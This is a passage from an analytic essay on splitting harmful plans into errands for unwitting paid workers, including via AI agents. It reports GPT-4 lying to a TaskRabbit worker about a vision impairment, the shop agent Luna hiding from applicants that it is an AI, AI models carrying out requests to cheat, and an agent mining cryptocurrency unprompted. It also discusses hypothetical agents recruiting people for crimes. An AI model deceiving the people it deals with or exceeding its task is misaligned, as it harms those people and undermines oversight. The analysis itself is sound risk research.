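Their own experiment, with 80 people in Poland, used a milder procedure that stopped at 150 volts. Half of the participants only tested the learner, as in the original, and 36 of those 40 continued to the end. The other half had taught him the material first, and 31 of those 40 continued. That difference could be due to chance, but the experimenter had to urge the second group on more often, by a statistically significant margin. People may object a little sooner when they have had more contact with the person who gets hurt, and unwitting workers usually have none.

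Milgram's participants were far less obedient when they saw other people refuse. In one variation, two other "teachers", both actors, refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. Compartmentalisation removes this influence, because workers who never meet cannot see each other refuse.

### Why workers seldom ask

Strange requests are common on micro-task platforms. PBS's *Inside Amazon's hidden science factory* mentions a job that paid a dollar for prank-calling somebody's friend and another that paid six cents for titling a pornographic film from a set of screenshots. It also describes a worker named Marshall who had completed roughly 20,000 academic surveys in five years. Researchers often conceal what a study is about so that participants will behave naturally, as Cohn and colleagues did with their graphs. A worker who has dealt with many honest requesters who hid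 their purpose has learned that a missing explanation is usually harmless.

Checking also costs workers more in lost earnings than most tasks pay. HuffPost's *Amazon Mechanical Jerk*, a post by a contributor who had hired workers on the platform, cites a 2010 estimate that most of them earned about $1.25 an hour. At that rate, a worker who spent five minutes looking up a requester gave up about ten cents, twice what the credit-card task paid. If one task in a thousand had a harmful hidden purpose, a worker who spent five minutes checking each task would need about 83 hours, worth about $104, to find one, even if five minutes were always enough to discover the purpose.

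Workers had little time to consider what a task was for. They were paid by the task, so they earned more by working faster. Each job also had a time limit, as *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* (2010) explains, and finishing it did not guarantee payment.

A requester who disliked the work could reject it without paying. *Taking A HIT* (2016) notes that the worker then lost time and reputation as well as pay, and that Amazon stayed out of such disputes. When the researchers asked workers to comment on parts of the platform's rules, 437 of the 1,092 comments were about problems with rejected work. A poor record could also disqualify a worker from later jobs. For example, Cohn and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 500 jobs with an approval rate of 95% or more.

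According to Academe Blog's *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* (2021), workers whose work had been rejected could write to the requester, but the requester did not have to reply. A question about a task's purpose was probably no more likely to get an answer. Cohn and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk did not reward workers for reporting an unethical job, and that those who reported one instead of doing it gave up the pay. They also suggest that some people may have taken the false graph job because they expected someone else to do it if they refused.

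### Workers who asked, refused or organised

Many workers would nonetheless like to know more. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports a survey of people who label text for language software, in which nearly half wanted more information about where their labels would end up. They may have wanted it mainly to do the job better, since the question was one of several about how clear the instructions were. But an honest requester who explains the context to help workers do the job also gives them a chance to object.

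The HuffPost contributor paid 105 American workers fifteen cents each to answer questions about their responsibilities. The survey was informal and small, so its figures are only a rough guide. About 61% agreed that workers on the platform should consider whether a requester was using their work unethically, but only 34% had ever looked up a requester. Of all the workers surveyed, 68% had come across a task they thought was unethical, and 39% of those, or about 28 people, had reported one to Amazon. The post gives the example of a job that paid people to vote in a contest, which a worker could recognise as unfair from the instructions alone.

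Other workers became suspicious because of what a task showed them, as Kauffman did with the desert footpaths, or where it sent them, as the Premise user in Kabul did with the mosques. Outlining trees for Project Maven would have given neither of them such a clue.

In the credit-card experiment, a few workers went further than refusing and contacted the researchers about the task that was sending people to copy the details. Lasecki and colleagues suggest that requesters could show sensitive work to reliable workers like these first, and release it to everybody else only if the first group reports no concerns. This would protect an honest requester from an attack, but it would not help workers whose own requester was dishonest.

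Workers also warned each other and swapped advice on forums such as Turker Nation. The requesters who hired them could already reject their submissions, and two researchers, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, built Turkopticon so that workers could rate requesters in return and steer others away from the bad ones. Turkopticon also connected people who otherwise worked alone, which could in principle help them recognise a suspicious set of tasks.

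Workers often used sites such as Turker Nation and Turkopticon to find out whether a requester paid, and this could give them false confidence about everything else. Christin and colleagues checked both sites while they were paying workers to run an unknown program. Workers had rated the job as legitimate because the money arrived on time and their antivirus software had not flagged the program, though neither fact was strong evidence that it was safe. One Turkopticon user wrongly believed that the program was scanning for open network connections, and was happy to let it do so for the money.

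Christin and colleagues add that accomplices could have written such favourable reviews. Even honest reviews would be of limited use against a carefully divided plan. Workers can share information about a requester they have in common, but an initiator can post each part under a different name, as Lasecki and colleagues did with their two tasks.

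## AI agents that hire people

An AI agent could write and post the tasks in a split plan for an initiator, or could be the initiator itself. The workers would still see only an errand, a price and a name. But the agent could write a hundred errands as easily as two, answer workers' questions at any hour, and combine the results as they came in.

### An imagined AI and a real TaskRabbit worker

Writers on AI risk described an AI using unwitting people to carry out its plans long before any system could do so. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligent AI that starts with only an internet connection and tries to build its own technology. Because it cannot do physical work itself, it orders parts from commercial suppliers who do not know what they are making. It then gets one person to assemble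 the parts, perhaps through payment, blackmail or a false story.

Yudkowsky was illustrating how quickly a mind without a body might gain physical power. Nearly all the difficulty in the story is in the science, which the AI has solved before it contacts anyone. Recruiting looks easy by comparison, because the AI needs only one willing or gullible person out of everybody online. Unlike the burglar, the AI gives even the combination step to someone who need not know its purpose.

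When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published the best-known early test of whether a real AI system could recruit a person. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had examined whether early versions of the model could gather resources and copy themselves to new computers without help. In one exercise, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, so it wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the model, which the testers had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

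The testers helped GPT-4 a great deal. It could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its steps on the website. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who reviewed the testers' notes in *Did GPT-4 Hire and Then Lie to a TaskRabbit Worker to Solve a CAPTCHA?* (2023), points out that a person also suggested TaskRabbit. GPT-4 itself came up with the lie. Overall, the testers found the model ineffective at gathering resources or copying itself.

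The exchange is still a fair example of the difficulty workers face. This worker asked exactly the right question, and one plausible sentence was enough to answer it.

### What an agent needs and what people supply

An AI agent can now hire people without a researcher operating the website for it. To do so, the agent needs to be able to post a task, pay and exchange messages. RentAHuman, the marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets software do all three. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes how people list their skills and location on the site. Agents then search the profiles and assign work through a programming interface, a set of commands that a program sends to a site instead of clicking its buttons. Workers receive payment in stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value.

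On its home page, RentAHuman tells customers to state the task, the place and the proof they want back. They can then choose a worker or let an agent choose. The site holds the money in escrow until the customer approves the proof. Customers can see whether a worker's profile is verified, but the page doesn't describe a similar way for workers to check customers.

AI agents mostly hire people to be physically present somewhere. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events among the jobs on offer. People also supply a legal identity, since an agent cannot sign a lease in its own name or show a passport to a cryptocurrency exchange. People can also prove that they are human, which was all that GPT-4 needed from the TaskRabbit worker and the spammers needed from visitors to their pornography pages.

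### What the listings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar collected every public listing on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site opened. They each sorted the 303 listings separately, then settled their disagreements. Of the 99 listings that came through channels built for software, 47 used a connection designed for AI models and 52 used a key that any program can use.

The median price across all the listings was $25 per worker, after the researchers excluded two joke offers of about a million dollars. They sometimes describe this figure as the cost of abuse, but most of the six classes of abuse they identified were cheaper.

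| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and checking facts | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library and confirm its opening hours |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create email accounts for someone else |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with places for 500 people |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a given link |
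| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews as another person |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assist with one-time passwords |

Most of these jobs would look improper to a worker reading the description, much like the bulk accounts that Motoyama and colleagues found on Freelancer.com. The reconnaissance class is different, and it matters most for a split plan. An account with the display name "Claude" wanted photographs of a glacier with the location data left in. Another listing asked someone to bring a cold soft drink to a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Neither the workers nor the researchers could see what the drink was for, though counting it as a security problem seems harsh. A third listing, which is harder to excuse, asked for someone to track down a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person.

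The counts are also uncertain. The six classes contain 35 listings, or 12% of the total, but Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 cases of abuse, or 17%, when they test screening rules. They do not explain the difference.

#### People or agents?

Some accounts posted much faster than a person normally would by hand. The busiest account on the channel for AI models posted 20 listings under three names, typically 28 seconds apart. Across all the software channels, 42% of listings were posted within a minute of the previous one, compared with 17% on the ordinary website. But someone with a short script can post just as quickly, so the speed shows that software posted the listings, but not who decided what to post.

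Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site for abuse, but only suggestive evidence of agents buying work that their owners had not approved. For example, an account called "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a program for writing code, and the programmer may not have noticed. Another account wrote "I need a body" in an advertisement that offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and gave the positions of the screws. The researchers also warn that an attacker could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in text that it reads, but they saw no sign of this.

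#### Was any listing part of a larger plan?

Nothing in the study shows that a listing was one part of a divided harmful plan. The closest match in form is a group of seven listings from a system called GroundAssist. They asked workers to phone an organisation and send what they learned to a web address, where software would collect and combine the answers. The aim seems to have been to help a program check facts it could not check on its own, such as a library's opening hours, which are public.

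The collection may not have worked. At least one listing gave a return address beginning 127.0.0.1, which always points to the computer being used, so a worker who followed the link would have sent the answer to their own machine. Mehta and Deshkumar take the address as a sign that software wrote the listing without a person checking it. They are probably right, but the address also suggests that nobody was receiving the results.

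The larger schemes in the study are hypothetical. In one, workers check whether certain staff are at a building. In another, they phone organisations with a script and pass on what they are told, believing they are doing harmless research. The researchers built these scenarios from types of task they had seen on the site, but did not observe anyone combining them.

#### The screening test

Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple rules to see whether basic screening would have caught the abuse. Some flag particular language, such as requests to create accounts, share passwords, help with login codes or keep a job confidential. Others flag contact through outside messaging apps, campaigns to gain followers, and listings that offer many places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, or 17.2%. The researchers had classed 51 of these as abuse, so there was one false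 positive. The rule about many cheap places flagged 35 of the 52, including the false positive.

The rules would probably do worse on new listings. The researchers wrote the rules after sorting the same 303 listings, so they already knew what to catch. They also reclassified two borderline listings as abuse after the rules flagged them, and did not count obvious tests and spam as false positives. The test does support the more modest conclusion that the site was not doing even simple screening. Requests for up to 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up as long as their posters wanted.

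A more basic weakness of rules like these is that they examine one listing at a time. A carefully split plan is designed so that no single listing contains anything to flag.

### How many people has RentAHuman found work for?

The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gave the platform's figure as more than 776,000 in July, and the site claimed over 787,000 profiles on its home page in early December. If these numbers are comparable, the site has barely grown since July.

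Many of the profiles may not belong to anyone who is looking for work. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) describes what the German newspaper *Die Zeit* found when it investigated the site in early 2026. Christopher Helm, a researcher in business computing, had discovered that anyone could download the site's internal data without a password. Of 500,000 profiles, more than 400,000 were duplicates and two-thirds of the rest were blank, which leaves at most about 33,000 usable profiles. Every profile showed zero bookings.

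The newspaper's reporter, Eva Wolfangel, also spoke to three people who had said publicly that a bot named Memeothy hired them through the site. All three admitted that they had approached the bot themselves and dealt with it on the social network X.

Artificial Studio sells AI tools and ends its article with an advertisement for them. It concludes that none of the story about agents hiring people was true, which goes further than the evidence it reports. RentAHuman lets customers book a person directly or post an open listing, and the zeros may cover only the direct bookings. Mehta and Deshkumar's data show 295 filled places on listings. Still, that is only 2.4% of the 12,049 places on offer, and 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" had no worker recorded against them. (The study also says that 97.4% of listings were at least partly filled, but its own table has 168 of the 303 still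 open.)

People who tried the site had similar experiences. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent in a screenshot, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* mentions a $40 errand to collect a parcel that attracted 30 applicants and remained undone. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He offered his services for five dollars an hour, but no agent contacted him. When he applied for jobs himself, an agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. Rogers hesitated, and Adi sent ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him, which he found off-putting.

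The company has since claimed real customers. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, its profile on the start-up investor's website, mentions a laundromat managed by an AI and data collection for AI and robotics firms, but does not give the number of jobs workers have completed. A founder's biography there also claims recurring revenue of $20,000 a month within two weeks of opening. This revenue need not have come from agents hiring people. Artificial Studio reports that some job-seekers paid $10 a month for verification, and 2,000 job-seekers paying that fee would account for all of it.

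### Agents that run shops

Two businesses set up by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real work, provide much better evidence that agents can hire people. In San Francisco, the company took a three-year lease on a shop and gave an agent called Luna a corporate credit card and a budget of $100,000. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona has run a café since April 2026.

Both agents recruited staff through ordinary channels. Mona advertised on LinkedIn, according to an Associated Press story cited in Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Mona read the applications for a barista job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without help. Luna hired two full-time workers for its shop in much the same way. Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna chose not to tell some candidates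 it was an AI, because it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them.

That choice resembles GPT-4's false claim in 2023 that it had a vision impairment, but Luna's choice is more worrying in one respect. GPT-4 was answering a direct question in a test that researchers had steered towards TaskRabbit. Luna withheld a fact that might have put applicants off while filling ordinary vacancies in a shop, even though its employer had nothing to hide.

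The agents were much weaker at managing the staff they had hired. SFist (2026) reports that Luna got the shop ready for its opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, along with tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, which is the amount of text it can process at once. When an old order drops out of that window, the agent can no longer take that order into account.

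In August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had also forgotten the staff policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings before it recommended the dismissal, and that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

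Forgetting harms a split plan more than over-ordering supplies such as gloves. Whoever divides a goal has to remember which worker has each part, which parts have come back and how they fit together. An agent that loses track may send two people on the same errand, fail to notice that a part never arrived, or contradict the cover story it told a worker earlier. Designers can reduce the problem by having the agent keep written records, and newer models can work on a task for far longer than those of early 2026, so this weakness may not last.

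Neither business has done well. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), citing SFGate, described the shop in September as having no customers and losing money fast. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more. But the hiring worked in both cases, and a shop can fail just because nobody wants what it sells, which would not stop someone with a harmful goal who does not need customers.

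It worked partly because a company backed the agents. Luna could order stock and change the staff's hours without asking anybody, according to *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name. But people had to sign the lease, and Andon Labs still approves significant purchases, as Moneywise reports. The shop's workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. An agent without a backer would have had no lease, payment card or lawful way to employ anyone.

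### How near is the risk?

People who think the danger is close can argue that planning and persuasion, once seemingly the hard parts, are no longer obstacles. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. Their work had to be divided, checked and combined on a scale that few human initiators could manage. Getting a dozen strangers to take turns watching a house is far simpler in principle, although strangers are less obedient than agents and some will not turn up.

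*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems beat debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading someone to run an errand under a false pretext is a different task, but if anything it should be easier, since the worker gets paid. An agent can also write a different cover story for each worker and patiently answer every question, which would take a human initiator hours. Rogers's ten messages from Adi show that persistence can backfire, but an agent that is told this can easily send fewer.

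The opposing argument is that an agent still depends on people away from the screen. Money has to come from an account, which usually belongs to somebody. Cryptocurrency weakens this link, but exchanges often ask for identity documents before converting ordinary money into coins. An agent that needs its own account must therefore find a person to open one, and that person can see the name and bank involved and may well guess that something is wrong.

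Workers are unreliable too. Suppose a plan needs ten people and each has a 90% chance of doing the job properly and on time. If their failures are independent, all ten will succeed only about 35% of the time. With a spare worker for each job, the chance rises to about 90%, but the plan then involves twenty people who might become suspicious or mention the task to a friend. Unreliable workers would be much less of a problem for plans that only pool answers.

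Another obstacle is that the model may refuse. When a person asks an agent to divide a harmful goal into tasks, the agent's training to refuse harmful requests applies at the one point where the whole plan is visible. This protection is weaker when the person's instructions are vague, and it offers no protection against an agent that pursues a harmful goal of its own, like the one in Yudkowsky's story.

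There is no confirmed case of an AI agent splitting a harmful goal into tasks for people who did not know the purpose. This is some evidence for the sceptics' view, but a successful plan of this kind might never come to light. Agents that can hire people without help have also been in public use for less than a year, so there has been little time for a case to occur, let alone reach a court.

Both sides of this argument have given RentAHuman too much weight. Its hundreds of thousands of profiles do not show that agents are directing large numbers of workers. Its lack of recorded bookings is also poor evidence that agents cannot hire, because Luna and Mona found staff without it. An agent with an email address, a phone line and a company card can use the same job sites as any other employer, and most applicants would have no reason to ask whether it was an AI.

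For now, a person using an agent as an assistant is a more realistic danger than an agent acting alone. The person already has a bank account and a legal identity, and supplies the harmful aim, while the agent writes the advertisements, answers applicants and tracks the results. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence only of this kind of misuse, though most of the people they caught were buying email accounts.

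## How splitting the work gives the initiator deniability

An initiator who leaves the errands to an agent, or to any other go-between, also has more deniability, which is the ability to dispute having ordered, intended or known of the harm. If the police question the burglar who paid three strangers to watch a house, he can say that somebody else hired them, that he hired them only to take photographs and deliver leaflets, or that he did not know anyone would use their answers to plan a break-in.

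### Three denials

"It was not me" is a denial of identity that relies on intermediaries. The strangers dealt with an account on a website and never saw the burglar's face. Siti Aisyah, one of the two women accused of killing Kim Jong-nam, knew her recruiter as James, who claimed to be Japanese. This denial can last for years, but a single record connecting the initiator to the account is enough to disprove it, and people will then be slower to believe anything else the initiator says.

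An initiator who says "I did not order that" admits hiring people but disputes what he told them to do. This denial relies on each witness knowing only one part of the plan. A man hired by a burglar to deliver leaflets, for example, can testify only that he delivered them. The denial may even be literally true, because a burglar who breaks into the house himself has not ordered anyone to do anything harmful.

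An initiator who wants to claim ignorance has to give instructions that name a result but not a method. A manager who tells a deputy to get hold of a rival's customer list by Friday can claim to have expected a lawful purchase. Someone who divides a burglary into errands can hardly claim ignorance, because dividing a plan requires understanding how its parts fit together. The initiator can make this denial only when someone else divides the work. A micro-task platform can keep workers ignorant of the purpose, but an AI agent that divides the work can also leave the initiator ignorant of the method.

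### Letting somebody else be selfish

Economists have tested whether people use go-betweens to avoid responsibility, usually with small sums of money. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with another person or hired an agent to decide for them. The other person received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that the person who hires feels less responsible while the agent feels they are just carrying out orders, so the result can be more selfish than either would have chosen alone.

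Other people also blame us less for what we delegate. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. A fair split gave everyone five points. An unfair one gave the first two players nine each and the last two one each. The first player could choose the split or leave the choice to the second, who then had to make it. One of the last two players could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

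In another version, the first player could hand the choice to a computerised die that picked the unfair split 40% of the time. The table shows the average punishment when the outcome was unfair.

| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from first player | Points taken from second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player, in the die version | 4.64 | 0.35 |
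| The die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Handing the choice to a second player cut the first player's punishment by about 69%, even though everyone in the game could see who had delegated to whom. The punishers seem to have reasoned that the second player could have chosen fairly but didn't.

An unwitting worker is more like the die than the second player, because the worker does not knowingly make a selfish choice or share in the gain. Delegating to the die cut the punishment by only 36%. If the facts come out, an initiator may therefore be punished more for using unwitting workers than for using an accomplice who knew the plan. This is a guess based on a game without deception, but it suggests that using unwitting workers protects an initiator mainly by making the facts hard to establish.

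The first players seem to have understood the advantage of delegating. Only 17% delegated the choice when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. Delegating also paid best, with an expected 5.93 points after punishment, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other students played the game ten times, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. The punishers did not become harsher towards delegation, even after seeing it repeatedly.

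### Asking a machine for profit

People can instruct a machine in ways that would make little sense with a human helper, such as by setting a dial. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* to vary how openly people had to ask for cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a two as a six earned four extra cents.

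Some of the 597 people in the first study reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. Others wrote rules stating what a machine should report for each roll, and about 75% of them asked for honest reports. Among people who chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, about half were honest. A last group only set a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and about 15% of them chose full accuracy. In a second study, 801 people could decide whether to delegate, and the figures were nearly the same among those who did.

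The dial result is less dramatic than it looks. The researchers counted six of the dial's seven settings as cheating, so someone who turned it at random would have appeared honest only one time in seven, or about 14%. The main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead. Even so, some people may have chosen a middle setting because it seemed moderate, without thinking of it as a small lie.

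Instructions in plain language, which is how most people instruct an AI agent, led to much less cheating than the dial did. In a further study, people said that about 25% of their instructions asked for dishonest reports, and there was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from human helpers. In a version about tax, there was a small difference. On average, people intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human helpers to declare 85.0%.

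The human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, compared with about 60% to 95% for the AI models. Those models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now well out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current agent would do. The requests people were willing to make depend much less on the model.

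Some participants only hinted at what they wanted. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". The participant could truthfully say that this was not an order to cheat. But if the hint was clear enough for the machine to act on, anyone who later reads the message can understand it too.

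#### Results from 2026

Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026), a team that included two of the same researchers, repeated the comparison with 600 people and three language models in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*. Each person told a human or an AI helper how strongly to put profit ahead of accuracy, and a charity bore the cost of any lies. The charity lost more when the helper was an AI.

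The researchers then showed the instructions to 300 observers, who could pay to report an instruction and transfer the cheat's gain to the charity. Observers were more likely to report an instruction the more unethical it was, whether it was addressed to a person or an AI. The AI helpers received worse instructions, so observers reported those more often, which cancelled out the extra harm. Vague goals did not protect the people who wrote them from observers who could read them and were willing to pay to report them. Outside a laboratory, though, usually no such observer reads a private user's instructions to an agent.

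Delegating can also ease a person's conscience when there is no profit in it. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments in which 5,639 participants were asked to choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and vitamin supplements for seven. People handed the choice over significantly more often when they could give it to an AI than when they could give it to another participant. They also rated the AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, especially if the donation was real. Someone who says "I thought it knew what it was doing" may therefore have come to believe it because it was convenient.

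Whether other people accept this excuse is less certain. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. This is surprising because Bartling and Fischbacher found that delegating to a die shifted less blame than delegating to a person. Perhaps people see a machine, unlike a die, as making a decision. But in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged unfair offers less appropriate when a machine made them on someone's behalf than when a human made them. The results may be compatible, since these participants were rating the offers rather than deciding whom to punish. Even so, a user who delegates to a machine can't count on everyone blaming it.

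### "Make me lots of money"

A user would have the most deniability if they could profit from a crime by asking only for something lawful. In Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people on the freelance site Fiverr to register a company and organise meetings. The user returns weeks later and is shocked by what it has done. Krook argues that nobody may be responsible, because the user and the developer did not intend a crime, the law does not treat the agent as a person, and the workers may not have known what they were part of. This is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person or organisation can properly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for machines whose behaviour their makers cannot foresee.

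The user's shock could be real. Krook mentions an AI agent at Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training, although its task had not called for it. But a user who hopes for a crime, or doesn't care either way, can type the same five words as one who would be horrified. The user who hopes for a crime gets the money and an excuse if the agent does something illegal, and loses nothing by being vague if it earns the money lawfully.

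In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) measured how much people would blame such a user. They gave each of about 160 people one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and had them rate the blame from 0 to 100.

| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
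| Money | 50 | 74 |
| Nothing of the kind; the AI chose the goal itself | 49 | 73 |

Participants' blame of the user fell by 37 points when the request left out the method. It fell almost no further when the request for money was left out too, so people blamed a user who had set the AI looking for money about as much as one whose AI had started doing so unprompted. In a further version that included the system's developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but they did not see the AI as less of one.

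The stories stated exactly what each party had done, so these ratings show how people judge a user whose account they accept. A real user would first have to convince investigators that their account is true. A rating of 50 out of 100 is also far from excusing the user.

When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking, participants saw the person as the greater cause of the harm. Unlike the workers in a split plan, that person knew about the hacking, but the result suggests that if an AI agent ran such a plan, people might first suspect the workers it had hired.

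#### The prompt, the logs and what the user did next

But few users type one sentence and then have no further contact with the agent. An agent that hires people has to write to them, pay them and keep track of their answers, which can leave a written record. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A log, if somebody has kept one, gives the exact words and the time of a conversation that a human go-between could forget or refuse to describe.

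Krook expects prosecutors to use prompts and chat logs against users who set out to commit a crime, and cites a 2025 order in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against Microsoft as a precedent for requiring that they be preserved. That was a civil copyright case, so it is only a loose guide to criminal investigations.

Logs are also useful against a user whose first prompt was innocent. Suppose two people each tell an agent to make money, and each receives $50,000 a week later. One asks where the money came from, learns that the agent is running a pyramid scheme, stops it and calls the police. The other opens the agent's report, reads that new members' fees are paying the old members, and tells it to recruit faster. After that message, the second user can no longer claim ignorance, however vague the first instruction was.

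It is hard to judge a user who never opens the report. Spending the money without asking questions looks bad, but a lazy and trusting person might do the same. How much a court can infer from it depends on the legal tests of intent. Some of this ambiguity depends on how the system is designed. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an instruction. If an agent had to describe its method and get approval before it hired anyone, its user would find it much harder to deny knowing the method.

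### What undoes a denial

Krook compares crimes by groups of AI agents to the "many hands" problem in business ethics, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. A split plan looks like this to the workers, who each did a small task. But one person, or one agent acting for that person, chose all the tasks, and investigators who connect them can often trace them to whoever chose them.

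#### Workers as witnesses

Every worker is a potential witness. Workers who don't know the purpose still know how they got the job, what they had to do, when, and how much they were paid. Aisyah could not have said why anyone wanted Kim Jong-nam dead, but she had put pictures of James on Facebook, and her lawyer could tell the court what James had paid her. Unwitting workers also have less reason than accomplices to keep quiet, although some will worry that nobody will believe them.

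When the initiator divides the work among more people, each of them can reveal less, but there are more potential witnesses. If each worker independently has a 5% chance of going to the police after hearing about the burglary, there is a 14% chance that at least one of three workers will go, and a 46% chance with twelve. A single report about leaflets may mean nothing to the officer who takes it, but if there has been a break-in at the same address, the officer has a reason to look for the other errands.

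#### Payments

Wages also leave records, even when they are only a few cents. A platform that holds money in escrow, as RentAHuman does, needs to know whose money it is holding and whom to pay. Spanish police found the investment-fraud network through such records, rather than through anything a mule said. However, a payment identifies an account, which may belong to another deceived worker. Investigators would then reach another witness before they reached the initiator.

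#### The combination step

Someone has to collect the separate results, and that person has the most to explain. An honest customer might want a photograph of a street, a list of free parking spaces or a leaflet delivery, but it is much harder to think of an innocent reason for wanting all three for one house in the week before a burglary. Splitting the work then counts against the burglar. He could have called a simple break-in an impulse, but three paid errands show that he prepared, and the invented property listing shows that he had something to hide from the photographer.

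Knowing who benefited helps investigators decide where to look, but it is a weaker clue because people often gain from crimes they had nothing to do with, as an heir does when a stranger kills a rich uncle. Benefit is much stronger evidence when the person who gained also received the results or paid for the work.

### When the accused is a state

In Monroe, the decoys no longer concealed the robber's identity once the police had traced Anthony Curcio. Investigators usually test a private person's denial by searching their home, phone and bank account, and a court then decides whether to believe it.

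Investigators in Malaysia also pieced together much of the plan to kill Kim Jong-nam, but the four North Korean suspects were out of reach and Malaysia never officially accused their government. The killing is easier to link to four men than to the government that may have sent them, because any orders would be in that government's own files.

A state's denial can succeed even when few people believe it, because the state can refuse to hand over suspects and documents, and other governments may have their own reasons not to press the matter. Foreign governments can still impose sanctions without the proof a criminal court would require. A state also has to share the secret with more people than a lone burglar does, and any of them may talk later.

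Companies have less deniability than states because courts and reporters can obtain their documents. Premise could say that its proposal to "safeguard true intent" described only what it might do for the military, but it could not deny writing the phrase.

The people a state recruits do not share its protection. After the "quest game" in Kharkiv, Ukrainian investigators placed one group's organiser in custody, but the teenagers' contact was in Russia and could be accused only in his absence.

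## Who is liable in criminal law

Once investigators have traced the errands to the burglar, a court must decide what crime he committed and whether the three strangers he hired are also liable. For most crimes, the prosecution must prove both a guilty act (*actus reus*), such as entering someone's house without permission, and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), such as intending to steal once inside. The burglar meets both requirements, but the stranger who photographed the street entered no house and did not mean to steal anything.

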